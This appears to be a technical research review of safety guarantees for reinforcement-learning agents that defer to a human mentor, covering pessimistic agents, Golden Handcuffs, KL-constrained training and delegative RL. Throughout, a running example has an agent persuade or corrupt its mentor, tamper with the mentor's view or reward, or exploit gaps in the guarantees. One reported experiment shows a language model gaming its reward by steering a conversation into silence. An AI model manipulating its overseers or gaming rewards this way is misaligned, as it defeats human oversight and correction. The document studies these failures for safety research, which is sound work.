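Scoring the future with a past reward function can reinforce a person's early mistakes. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that always uses the person's initial judgements. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the system's best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot trained this way could encourage unhealthy thoughts that a patient endorsed at the start, even if the patient would have come to question them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues avoid some of this problem by using the current step's reward function, which the user can keep correcting.

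These remedies depend on the assumption of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Many mentor designs break this assumption. If the mentor both gives the reward and chooses actions, its disposition affects the state of the task directly whenever it takes over. If a designer cuts the arrow from the mentor's disposition to the reward, the path through the mentor's own actions remains, and the agent may still gain by changing what the mentor will do. The same problem arises for an agent that treats the mentor's choices as evidence about its objective, if those choices take effect in the world. It doesn't arise in this form in the design of Plaut and colleagues, where the mentor only demonstrates an action. This argument is an inference from the assumptions of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues,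 not a result in their paper.

A diagram also can't distinguish tampering from teaching. If the ten reports are accurate and the shortcut really is safe, the mentor has learned something, but the diagram has the same arrow from the agent's conduct to the mentor's disposition. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues have the designer list the conditions under which the reward function should come to match the intended one, and they define tampering as causing one of those conditions to fail. For a mentor, the list might include that the reports are true and that the mentor sees the raw measurements. Writing the list requires a judgement about people that the diagram doesn't help with.

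An unchanged mentor can also give a wrong answer if the agent has altered what the mentor sees. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat this separately and add a node for the link between the state of the task and the observation on which the reward is based. In their grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. When the agent and the reward function share one camera, the agent loses information by blocking it, which weakens its incentive to do so. If the mentor has a separate screen, the agent can falsify it and still see clearly, so that restraint is gone. A diagram that includes the mentor's disposition but not the mentor's view of the task will miss this path.

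### Strength, belief and side effects

Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of incentives. Under the score for matching the mentor, for example, the diagram has the same path through the mentor's disposition at every discount, yet persuasion benefits the agent only when the discount is close to 1. A path can also exist without any incentive, because persuasion can't raise the score if the sound mentor already gives 1 for every action. After finding a path, a reader still needs numbers, or at least an estimate of the agent's horizon and of how much it loses by influencing the mentor.

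The diagram describes the world as it is, but the agent plans using the world-model it has learned. Cohen and colleagues raise this caveat about their own boxed agent, whose diagram has no path from its actions through the outside world to the current episode's reward. The agent might come to believe that its reward is the number the computer's memory finally holds rather than the number the operator typed. It could then expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties of a diagram do not immediately imply good behaviour, so they add an assumption about the agent's world-models.

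Conversely, an agent may not know of an incentive that the diagram contains. Suppose that the mentor gives the reward, and the agent assigns probability *p* to the hypothesis that ten reports lead to full marks, *q* to the hypothesis that they lead to zero marks, and the remaining probability to their changing nothing. At a discount of 0.9, filing ten reports is worth about 0.5 + 0.17 × (*p* − *q*). The agent tries persuasion whenever *p* exceeds *q*, however small both are, because it loses no reward by filing the reports. A small difference between *p* and *q* in its initial beliefs can therefore decide whether it ever acts on the incentive.

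An agent that changes its mentor may not do so because of the incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive, which concerns what the best policies would gain or lose through a variable, from intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. Both require the same kind of path, so a diagram without such a path rules out both. When a path exists, only evidence about the particular agent can show whether it intended to change the mentor.

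A missing path does not exclude side-effect influence either. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may change a variable in the same way even though the variable has no effect on the utility. This happens in the running example if a report gives a reward of 0.51 and the agent chooses every action itself, so that the mentor's disposition does not affect the agent's score. The best policy is then to file reports forever, which persuades the mentor at the tenth step. The agent has no control incentive on the mentor's disposition, yet every optimal policy leaves the mentor recommending the shortcut to anyone who later asks for advice.

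Carey and colleagues also warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if the agent has an incentive on a proxy, another variable that moves with it. Suppose a designer removes every path through the mentor's disposition but rewards the agent for getting quick answers. A mentor who has stopped checking replies faster than one who still checks. The agent therefore gains from anything that speeds up the answers, including things that make the mentor careless. The designer can test for this by listing everything the agent is still scored on and asking which items would improve if the mentor's judgement got worse.

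## Testing the pessimistic agent's guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove four main results about their pessimistic agent. It eventually does at least as well as its mentor, it asks less and less often, it probably never causes an unprecedented event by itself, and it probably never does anything the mentor would never do. All four allow the mentor to react to the whole history. In the running example, though, an agent can persuade the mentor, end up in the trap and still satisfy three of them. Only the guarantee about unprecedented events makes this outcome unlikely, and it does so only under demanding conditions.

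### How the agent chooses

Cohen and Hutter set the agent's caution with a number β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. It scores each policy by its lowest value across these models and picks the policy with the highest score. That score is the agent's pessimistic value.

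Suppose nobody in the running example has yet taken the shortcut. The agent gives probability 0.9 to a harmless model, in which the shortcut gives a reward of 0.9 every time, and 0.1 to the true model, in which it leads to the trap. With β at 0.8, the agent keeps only the harmless model and takes the shortcut. With β at 0.95, it keeps both. The shortcut is then worth 0.099 in the worse model and careful work is worth 0.5 in both, so the agent works carefully.

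The agent asks the mentor when its estimate of the mentor's value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It makes this estimate from a randomly drawn mentor-model and world-model. It also asks when its pessimistic value is zero, which means that every policy earns nothing in at least one of the models it has kept.

The agent is therefore pessimistic about its own actions but not about the mentor's. This is sensible when the mentor is sound, because the mentor can explore more safely than the agent can, but it is dangerous when the mentor has been persuaded. Suppose the agent with β at 0.95 has filed ten reports, and gives equal probability to an always-sound mentor and to one whom ten reports persuade. If it draws the persuadable mentor and the harmless model, it expects the mentor to earn 0.9, which is 0.4 more than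 its own 0.5. The random margin is below 0.4 one time in five, so the agent asks with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09 at each step. Within ten steps, it has a 61% chance of handing the decision to a mentor who takes the shortcut. The agent would not take the shortcut itself, and it almost never asks the sound mentor in this example. This calculation applies Cohen and Hutter's definitions to the invented example and is not a result in their paper.

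### Plans that leave the mentor out

When the agent scores a policy, it assumes that the policy will choose every future action. The planning algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix likewise takes the best available action at each future step and has no branch in which the mentor acts. The agent decides whether to ask the mentor only after planning.

The pessimistic agent plans as if the mentor never acts, which removes one incentive to influence the mentor. Suppose that, in the running example, only the mentor may take the shortcut and the reward leaves out the damage. An agent that planned for the mentor's choices would gain by persuading the mentor to take the shortcut, but the pessimistic agent expects no such gain.

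The agent also has no incentive to keep the mentor's judgment sound. If filing a report gives a reward of 0.51 and careful work gives 0.5, filing reports forever is the better plan, and the harm done when a persuaded mentor takes over doesn't count against it. The agent can overestimate how well it will do, too. Once the mentor is persuaded, the agent in the previous calculation expects 0.5 from careful work, but its actual behavior, which includes a 9% chance of asking the mentor at every step, is worth about 0.30.

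The incentive to influence the mentor returns if the mentor also gives the reward. The world-models then have to predict how the mentor will score the agent, so careful work again loses to the plan to file ten reports and collect full marks. Leaving queries out of the plan does not prevent this, and only the worst-case calculation might.

### Matching the mentor's value

By Corollary 6 in Cohen and Hutter's paper, any shortfall of the pessimistic policy's true value below the mentor's shrinks to zero over time with probability 1. Both values are measured from the history so far.

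The proof is by contradiction. The assumption is that the mentor is ahead by some fixed margin infinitely often. While the mentor is ahead, the agent keeps asking with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. It therefore sees the mentor act for any given number of steps in a row, often enough to predict the results accurately. If the mentor's advantage came from those steps, the agent's own planning would find it, so the advantage must lie further in the future than any given number of steps. But discounting makes rewards that distant worth too little to sustain a fixed margin. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, everything beyond the first 44 steps carries less than 1% of the weight.

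In the running example, the standard that the agent has to meet falls twice.

| Point in the history | Value of the mentor's policy from there |
|---|---|
| Before any reports | 0.5 |
| After ten reports in a row | 0.099 |
| After anyone takes the shortcut | 0.01 |

Every policy is worth 0.01 in the trap, so an agent that takes the shortcut itself at the first step meets the standard at every later step, even if nobody could persuade its mentor. Corollary 6 therefore gives no protection against traps, whatever the mentor is like. It is useful as evidence that pessimism doesn't badly hurt the agent's performance, since an agent that stays out of the trap will earn at least as much as the mentor could.

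Cohen and Hutter would prefer a bound on total loss over a finite time, but they point out that traps rule out such regret bounds in general environments.

By Corollary 7, the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero, again with probability 1. The agent asks when the value under a sampled pair of models is clearly higher than its own pessimistic value, and by a more general form of Corollary 6, no pair that stays plausible can exceed it this clearly forever. The agent also asks when its pessimistic value is zero. These queries eventually stop because Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some fixed positive number, so the agent eventually always has a policy whose worst case is above zero.

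The agent can keep asking forever even if its probability of asking tends to zero. For example, it would ask infinitely often if the probability at step *t* were 1/*t*. Suppose the mentor is persuaded at step 10 and the agent asks at that rate afterwards. The chance that the persuaded mentor hasn't had a turn by step *T* is then 10/*T*, or 1% by step 1,000, and a single turn is enough for the trap. Corollary 7 gives no rate at which the probability falls, whereas Plaut and colleagues limit the number of queries over any finite period, under stronger assumptions.

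The agent learns about the mentor only when it asks, so an agent that rarely asks will be slow to find out that its mentor has changed.

### Respecting precedent

The main safety result, Theorem 11, concerns events. An event E is any set of histories that end in an action, and it happens when the current history, including the latest action, belongs to the set. "Someone has just taken the shortcut" is an event, and so is "someone has just sent an email to a client for the first time this month". The designer chooses limits on computing time and memory, and the agent's world-models are all the models that run within those limits. The theorem covers every event that a program can check within a corresponding limit. For these events,

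probability that the agent is never the first to cause E ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w)

Here *w* is the probability the agent initially gives the true world-model. The number c_E compares the initial probability of a modified world-model, described next, with that of the true one. It is smaller for events that take longer to describe.

The modified model is identical to the true world until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, both models predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E. If β is close enough to 1, the agent must keep the modified model in its set. Any policy that causes E at the next step then has a worst case of zero. The agent picks a different action if one has a worst case above zero, and otherwise asks the mentor.

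The remaining risk is that the true model's probability falls so low that the agent drops the modified model. By Doob's inequality, a standard result about random processes, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/*c* of its starting value is at most 1/*c*, whatever policy the agent follows. The bound in the theorem follows from this.

The designers need to know only how hard E is to check, not what E is. In an online summary of his work with Hutter, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead", which nobody can define formally.

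The theorem exempts actions that the mentor selects. If E is the shortcut, the agent probably won't be the first to take it, but the persuaded mentor may be, and the theorem would still hold. The event would then have a precedent, so the theorem would no longer restrict the agent either. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a catastrophe probably won't happen if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it. For a history-dependent mentor, that trust has to cover every history the agent might produce, including those with ten reports in a row.

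An example in Cohen and Hutter's paper shows how much the exemption can matter even when nobody can persuade the mentor. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent learns to prefer heads, and Cohen and Hutter prove that it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however close β is to 1. With probability 1, an observer who tests the coin will therefore become 99% sure that it is unfair, which would rarely happen with the mentor alone.

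The observer's verdict is an event that is easy to check, so by Theorem 11 an agent with β close enough to 1 is very unlikely to be the first to trigger it. Both results can hold only if one of the mentor's own flips usually triggers the verdict. The agent brings the history to the point where one more head is enough, and the mentor flips that head when asked. Cohen and Hutter do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their two theorems.

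### Doing only what the mentor might do

Corollary 12 applies Theorem 11 to events in which someone takes an action that the mentor would never take after the current history. The mentor can't cause such an event, so the exemption for the mentor's actions makes no difference. If the agent is never the first to cause it, it never happens. So the probability that the agent never takes such an action approaches 1 as β approaches 1, provided that a program can check the mentor's policy within the limits.

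In the running example, Corollary 12 permits every step towards persuasion before the mentor changes its mind. The sound mentor files a report one time in ten, so no single report is an action it would never take. The corollary restricts which actions the agent takes, but not how often it takes them.

After ten reports, the corollary is harmful. The persuaded mentor always takes the shortcut, so careful work is now an action the mentor would never take, and with β high enough the agent will probably avoid it. The agent instead takes the shortcut itself or asks the mentor, who takes it. If the persuaded mentor still worked carefully once in a thousand steps, the corollary would again permit careful work but not require it.

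### The tenth report as an unprecedented event

Theorem 11 can cover these examples if E is an earlier step that leads to the catastrophe. If nobody has ever filed ten reports in a row, the tenth report is an unprecedented event, and a program can check for it by counting. The theorem then protects the mentor from the agent even if the mentor wouldn't resist.

The table shows how the bound depends on its three inputs.

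| Case | 1 − β | c_E | w | Limit on the chance that the agent files the first tenth report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple event, cautious agent | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1% |
| The same, after a period in which the mentor makes every decision | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| An event that is harder to describe | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 100%, so no information |
| Simple event, less cautious agent | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | Above 100%, so no information |

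In the first case, the modified model, in which the tenth report ruins everything, starts with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. The agent always keeps any model with a probability above 10⁻⁷. The guarantee can therefore fail only if the true model's probability falls to a hundredth of its starting value, which has a chance of at most 1%. The second case follows Cohen and Hutter's suggestion that the mentor choose every action for a while first. The agent then learns about the world before it acts, and the true model's probability rises. This also suits a mentor the agent could persuade, because the agent has no influence during that period.

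The protection covers incentives as well as side effects. Corollary 14 shows that, with the same probability as in Theorem 11, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent, since any plan that includes the event has a pessimistic value of zero from that point on. Suppose the mentor also gives the reward, and ten reports lead to full marks. An ordinary agent gains by filing them, but the pessimistic agent gains nothing because it still considers a model in which the tenth report leads to zero reward forever.

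### Where this protection ends

The guarantee doesn't cover influence that already has a precedent. If the staff once filed ten reports in a row to test the system, the agent may do so too. Most ways of changing a person's mind are also familiar. For example, a mentor may slowly stop checking after a long run of ordinary, successful days, none of which is unprecedented in any simple sense. The event "the longest run of successful days so far" is easy to describe, but it happens so often that it soon has many precedents.

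The exemption for the mentor's actions also allows precedents to build up gradually. Suppose β is high enough to treat each longer run of reports as a new event. A mentor working alone takes about 1,110 steps, on average, to complete its first run of three reports, and about 11 billion to complete its first run of ten. Once the mentor has filed three in a row, the agent may do so too. If the agent asks the mentor right after a run of three, the mentor adds a fourth report one time in ten, and the agent may then file runs of four. Going from three to ten takes seven such additions, each needing ten queries on average, so about 70 well-timed queries can produce a run that would take the mentor alone about 11 billion steps. The agent never breaks a precedent, because the mentor files the report that first extends the run to each new length, including the tenth. The agent has no reason to time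 its queries this way, and Corollary 7 makes them rare, so this is a weakness in the guarantee rather than a prediction of what the agent will do.

Events outside the complexity limits are not covered either. Cohen notes in the online summary that "the agent takes an action which eventually causes E" is also an event, but may be much harder to check than E. The same applies to "an action that will probably persuade the mentor", since checking it requires predicting how the mentor will react. The definition of an event excludes changes in the mentor that leave no trace in the actions, observations and rewards. A designer can raise the limits to cover harder events, but this adds world-models, which must share the same total probability.

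An event that takes longer to describe has a smaller c_E, and so needs a β closer to 1. If each additional bit in a program's description halves its starting probability, c_E is about 10⁻³ for an event that takes 10 bits to describe and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for one that takes 100 bits. In the 100-bit case, keeping the failure bound at 1% with *w* at 10⁻² would require a β within about 8 × 10⁻³⁵ of 1. An agent that cautious keeps so many hostile world-models that, for every action, at least one may predict a bad outcome. Cohen writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident of its safety. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work for the Alignment Newsletter, says such an agent may end up always deferring to the mentor.

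Cohen expects that a much lower β would be enough to prevent one important failure, in which an agent seizes the means of giving it reward. The agent might have two hypotheses, one in which its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are and one in which it depends on which keys they press. If the agent keeps both, it expects that seizing the keyboard will leave the operators dissatisfied, so the plan scores badly. This argument doesn't carry over to persuasion, because a persuaded operator is satisfied and presses the right keys, so the plan scores well under both hypotheses. Only a hypothesis in which persuasion itself leads to low reward would count against it, and the agent may give such a hypothesis very little probability.

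### Later designs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the worst-case calculation with a simpler method. Their agent maximises ordinary expected value, but it starts out believing that rewards could be as low as −L, for some large number L, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After long experience of good rewards, it sees little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new. When the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for that step. Mentors also take over at random, with decreasing frequency, so that the agent can learn from them.

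This agent has a stronger performance guarantee than the 2020 agent. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it with the best of several mentors and prove that, over the first *T* steps, the number of steps at which it falls noticeably short of that mentor grows only slightly faster than *T* to the power 2/3. But they measure each mentor's value from the current history, as in Corollary 6, so the standard still falls when a mentor changes.

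The random handovers soon give a persuaded mentor a chance to act. With a discount of 0.9, the theorem's schedule has a 1% chance per step of starting a handover after the first million steps, and each handover lasts about 23 steps. In the running example, a mentor persuaded at that point would get control after about 100 steps on average, whatever the agent believed about the shortcut.

The new safety guarantee has no failure probability and doesn't depend on the starting probability of the true world-model. If L is at least 2 to the power K(E) + C, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that Ebtekar and Cohen do not calculate.

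They also extend the guarantee beyond the first occurrence. The agent's own policy can cause E for the *n*th time only if *n* × log²(*n* + 1) exceeds L × 2^(−K(E) − C), with logarithms to base 2. If L × 2^(−K(E) − C) is 1,000, the agent can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences. A single test by the staff would therefore no longer free the agent to file ten reports in a row. The agent could still exert influence that has hundreds of precedents.

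Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L that the guarantee needs, and a larger L raises the limit on how often the agent yields for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected number of steps at which it does so is at most L × ln(1/*w*) / (1 − γ). This limit is about 46,000 steps when L is 1,000, *w* is 10⁻² and the discount γ is 0.9.

The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as if it would never yield to a mentor, so the earlier points about incentives apply to it too. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their safety guarantees depend on the mentors never causing a bad event. They say that researchers must study how feasible this is, because each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies. Ten reports filed by the agent are an example. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraints, and that a mentor who then takes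 over might be unable to stop it.

Another way to keep an agent close to its mentor is to penalise it for departing from the mentor's behaviour. Developers of language models often base the penalty on the KL divergence between the agent and a reference policy. KL divergence is the average evidence, measured in nats, that an observer would gather that the agent rather than the reference policy was acting. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this constraint can be weak when the reference policy is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. After a simple unprecedented event, the imitator can't rule out that the person would start behaving in some simple new way. An agent can therefore follow a nearly reward-maximising policy with only a small KL divergence, however much data the imitator has seen.

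Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The model had a total budget of 20 nats per conversation and used much of it early on to reach a state where neither side said anything, which gave a steady, neutral reward. Staying silent then used almost none of the remaining budget. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching in about 89% of comparisons. Cohen and colleagues caution that the model and the training are too weak to show the full failure described in their theory.

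The proposed remedy is to use the pessimistic online imitator of Cohen and colleagues as the reference policy. This imitator very probably never overstates the mentor's probability of an action, so limiting divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the mentor. The agent should ask for help when it can't find an acceptable action.

Even a perfect reference policy doesn't stop the agent in the running example from persuading the mentor. A sound mentor files ten reports in a row with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so an agent that is certain to file them uses 10 × ln 10, or about 23 nats. A budget of 20 nats rules out certainty but still allows a probability of about 88%, and a budget of 10 nats allows about 46%. Once the mentor is persuaded, copying it uses none of the budget, because the reference policy now takes the shortcut too. Protecting the mentor requires a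 far smaller budget, such as 0.1 nats, which limits the probability of filing the ten reports to about 0.6%. These figures are calculated from the definition of the constraint and are not results from the paper.

### Approximating the agent

No computer can run any of these agents with the rich sets of models that the safety results need. Cohen calls the 2020 agent "definitely not tractable" and worries that approximations might ruin the safety results. He suggests replacing the worst-case calculation with an adversary, a second program that searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider a similar idea for the pessimistic imitator, using several trained models in place of the full set. They are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the models cover all the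 relevant possibilities.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates the margin for error in an approximate version of the Golden Handcuffs agent. This version relies on a learned predictor whose estimates of the agent's expected value may be wrong, and a number *b* limits how far the predictor's probabilities for whole runs can differ from the ideal ones. The ideal agent defers whenever its value is at or below a threshold. If the approximate agent defers whenever its estimate is at or below that threshold plus (L + 1) × *b*, it will defer in every case where the ideal agent would.

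The margin grows with L. With a threshold of −1 and an L of 1,000, an agent that expects a value of 0.5 can act for itself only if *b* is below about 0.0015. If *b* is 0.002, the agent always defers, because the raised threshold is above 1, the highest possible value. The paper adds that this doesn't prove that a larger L makes a real agent less safe, since changing L also changes the agent's values and perhaps its choices.

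A small average error in training is not enough to establish the margin. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* notes that the histories that matter for safety may be rare in training, and that the error limit has to be worked out again for the history the agent is in. One such history is ten reports in a row. The sound mentor produces it about once in 11 billion steps, so the mentor's records used to train the predictor will almost certainly not include it.

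## Testing delegation and ask-for-help bounds

The pessimistic agent's guarantees compare it with its mentor, so the standard falls when the mentor gets worse. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment, measured from the first step, and the agent can't lower that standard. But the theorem requires the mentor to avoid traps in every state, and a mentor who has been persuaded to enter one doesn't meet that requirement.

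### Delegation and the sane mentor

After each delegation, the agent observes the mentor's action and the new state. Kosoy measures performance by regret, the value of the best policy for the true environment minus the value of the agent's policy.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses and considers them equally likely. Each hypothesis is joint: it combines a guess about how the world responds to actions with a guess about how the mentor chooses in each state. All the hypotheses share the same states, actions and reward function. Every hypothesis must describe a mentor who is ε-sane in the world it describes, where ε is a small positive number. In every state, an ε-sane mentor:

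- never takes an action that loses long-run value, which means it never enters a trap
- has a probability greater than ε of taking some action that is optimal for every discount close enough to 1

A sane mentor can still be a poor one. Kosoy's example is a task in which no action has lasting effects. A mentor who picks actions at random is ε-sane in this task if ε is less than one divided by the number of actions. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would have large regret, so it has to learn to do better than the mentor.

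### How the agent certifies an action

Kosoy's algorithm has two settings, an interval length T and a probability threshold η. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws one hypothesis according to its current probabilities. It adopts an optimal policy for that hypothesis, choosing one whose actions the hypothetical mentor takes with probability greater than ε.
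2. At each step, the agent compares the policy's action with every hypothesis it still holds. If each of them gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in that state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and any action the mentor took.
4. The agent drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η.

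If the agent drops the hypothesis it drew, then until the interval ends it takes any action that passes the test, and it delegates if no action passes.

The test depends only on what the mentor might do. If the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes is one the real mentor might take, and a sane mentor never takes an action that leads to a trap. The main risk is that the agent has already dropped the true hypothesis. Kosoy shows that this happens with probability at most η(N − 1).

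Two hypotheses are enough to illustrate the test in the running example. In the trap hypothesis, the shortcut ruins everything, and the mentor works carefully 90% of the time and files reports 10% of the time. In the harmless hypothesis, the shortcut yields 0.9 every time, and the mentor takes the shortcut 20% of the time, works carefully 70% of the time and files reports 10% of the time. Both mentors are ε-sane for ε = 0.05.

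If the agent draws the harmless hypothesis, it would choose the shortcut. Under the trap hypothesis the mentor never takes the shortcut, so it fails the test and the agent delegates. Each time the mentor works carefully, the odds in favour of the trap hypothesis grow by a factor of 0.9/0.7. With η at 0.01, the agent drops the harmless hypothesis after the mentor has worked carefully 19 times, which takes about 21 delegations. From then on the agent does the work itself and never delegates again.

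### The bounds and their dependence on the discount

For a discount γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that the agent can achieve

regret < C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions, *t* measures the cost of mistakes that aren't fatal, and C is a constant that Kosoy doesn't calculate. An agent that fell into the trap early with probability *p* would have a regret of about 0.49*p* in the running example, however close γ was to 1. The bound therefore forces the probability of an early fall towards zero as γ approaches 1.

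The regret bound shrinks slowly because it scales with the fourth root of 1 − γ. Halving it takes a sixteenfold increase in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent cares about. The same increase doubles the bound on the number of delegations, so the bound on the share of steps delegated falls to about an eighth. With the two hypotheses above and C set to 1, the regret bound drops below 0.1 only when 1/(1 − γ) exceeds ten million steps. The designer must also choose η and T for one particular discount. Kosoy's choice makes η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

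The bound on delegations follows from how much the agent has to learn, which is ln N nats for N equally likely hypotheses. When an action fails the test, at least one hypothesis that the agent still takes seriously differs from another about what the mentor might do, so the agent learns from the mentor's answer. Kosoy proves that each delegation yields, on average, at least η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)) nats. With η = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and two hypotheses, the bound is an average of about 3,700 delegations, far more than the 21 in the example.

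This count also requires a fixed mentor. The proof treats every answer as a draw from one of the N policies on the list, so the answers can only narrow the list. If the mentor changes in a way that no hypothesis describes, the answers can rule out the hypothesis that is right about the world.

### What happens when the mentor has been persuaded

The calculations in this part apply Kosoy's algorithm to the invented example and are not results from the paper.

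If the state includes the number of consecutive reports, the theorem doesn't apply, because the mentor isn't sane at a count of ten. If the algorithm runs anyway, the agent can't certify careful work at that count, because the mentor never works carefully there. The agent therefore delegates, and the mentor takes the shortcut, even if the agent holds only the true hypothesis and knows that the shortcut is a trap.

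If the state omits the count, the mentor again appears sane and stationary, and the agent keeps the same two hypotheses. Careful work and reports tie for best under the trap hypothesis, and the mentor does each with probability greater than ε, so the algorithm may use reports as its policy for that hypothesis. In that case, the agent has an even chance of drawing the trap hypothesis in the first interval and filing reports throughout. If it does and T is at least ten, the reports persuade the mentor. Both hypotheses predict the same results from the reports, so the agent's probabilities stay even. Eventually it draws the harmless hypothesis, can't certify the shortcut, and delegates to the mentor, who takes the shortcut.

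The agent therefore ends up in the trap with probability at least one half. It has no incentive to persuade the mentor, but a tie between two harmless actions is enough to cause this. If the agent had first asked often enough to drop the harmless hypothesis, the same ten reports would do no damage, because it would have no further reason to delegate.

In the example so far, the mentor's first mistake is ruinous, so the agent has no time to draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose instead that the shortcut is ruinous only one time in five. Under the trap hypothesis the mentor still never takes it, because one use lowers the long-run value from 0.5 to about 0.40. If the persuaded mentor takes it once and nothing goes wrong, Bayes' rule removes the trap hypothesis, which gave that choice probability zero. With more hypotheses, the same choice would remove every one in which the shortcut is a trap.

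Only the harmless hypothesis remains, so the agent certifies the shortcut and takes it at every step. The chance that ten uses all go well is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, and on average the fifth use is ruinous. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the shortcut every time is worth about 0.33, less than the 0.5 from careful work and the 0.9 the agent expects.

The mentor's single answer outweighs any amount of direct experience. Each safe use of the shortcut is only 1.25 times as likely under the harmless hypothesis as under the trap hypothesis, so after ten safe uses an agent that learned from outcomes alone would have odds of about 9 to 1 that the shortcut is harmless, and would still have some reason for caution. The delegating agent has none after one use, because the mentor has in effect told it that a sane person considers the shortcut safe.

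It would make matters worse to try to prevent this by adding a hypothesis in which the shortcut is ruinous but the mentor takes it by mistake once in a thousand steps. The test accepts any action to which every remaining hypothesis gives a positive chance, however small. If the new hypothesis replaces the original trap hypothesis, the agent certifies the shortcut at the first step without asking anyone. Allowing for mistakes would require a different test, such as a minimum probability, and a new proof.

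### Corrupt states

An earlier version of the theorem addresses influence on the mentor directly. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, allows each hypothesis to label some states as corrupt, meaning that neither the mentor's answers nor the reward can be relied on there. The theorem assumes nothing about what the mentor does in a corrupt state. The mentor's policy may also depend on the history of actions and observations, provided that the following conditions hold after every history that ends in an uncorrupt state:

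- no action the mentor might take can lead to a corrupt state
- the mentor never takes an action that loses long-run value
- the mentor has a probability greater than ε of taking a nearly optimal action
- some nearly optimal action is certain to stay out of the corrupt states

Here "nearly optimal" means that any loss shrinks quickly as γ approaches 1. The starting state must be uncorrupt, and any two hypotheses that both treat a history as uncorrupt must agree about its reward. Under these assumptions, Kosoy proves that regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), as it does without corrupt states.

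The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single state that gives zero reward and has no exit. A nearly optimal action that avoids corruption is always available, so this replacement hardly changes the best achievable value. In the altered world the mentor is uncorrupted everywhere, so the original theorem applies. Real rewards are never negative, so the agent gets at least as much reward in the real world as in the altered one. The bound therefore carries over, and the agent treats corrupting its mentor like any other trap.

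The proof assumes only that every state is reachable from the start, so the result can cover environments with traps. A comment under the post suggests instead that the result covers only environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, which would rule out traps.

The conditions don't cover recovery from a corrupt state. Even if the mentor recovers after a day's rest, the agent plans as if the damage were permanent. This does little harm when there is a good way to avoid the damage, but it makes the theorem useless when there isn't. The table applies the conditions to four invented mentors.

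| Mentor | Condition at issue | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Is persuaded by ten reports in a row, and files a report one time in ten at every count | The mentor can reach the corrupt state by itself | No |
| Is persuaded by ten reports in a row, but never files the tenth | All four hold | Yes |
| Gives unreliable answers every night, whatever anyone does | No action stays out of the corrupt states | No |
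| Stops checking after 100 quiet days, which careful work brings about | The best action leads to the corrupt state | No |

The first row shows the mentor from the running example. It would very rarely persuade itself, but the condition concerns what is possible, however unlikely. Labelling a lower count as corrupt doesn't help, because this mentor can reach every count. Only states that the mentor would never enter if left alone can be labelled corrupt.

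### An incentive that the corrupt-state theorem removes

The second mentor in the table shows how the theorem can protect against an agent with a strong incentive. Suppose the mentor also gives the reward and, once persuaded, gives the maximum reward at every step. The agent holds a genuine hypothesis, in which ten reports lead to a better state and the mentor files a report one time in ten at every count. It also holds a corrupting hypothesis, in which the maximum reward means nothing and the mentor never files the tenth report.

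When the agent draws the genuine hypothesis, it files nine reports that pass the test. It can't certify the tenth, because the mentor has zero probability of filing it under the corrupting hypothesis. The agent therefore delegates, and the mentor works carefully instead of filing the report, which resets the count to zero. Each refusal is evidence against the genuine hypothesis, under which the mentor would refuse only nine times in ten. With η = 0.01, the agent discards the genuine hypothesis after 44 refusals, without ever receiving full marks.

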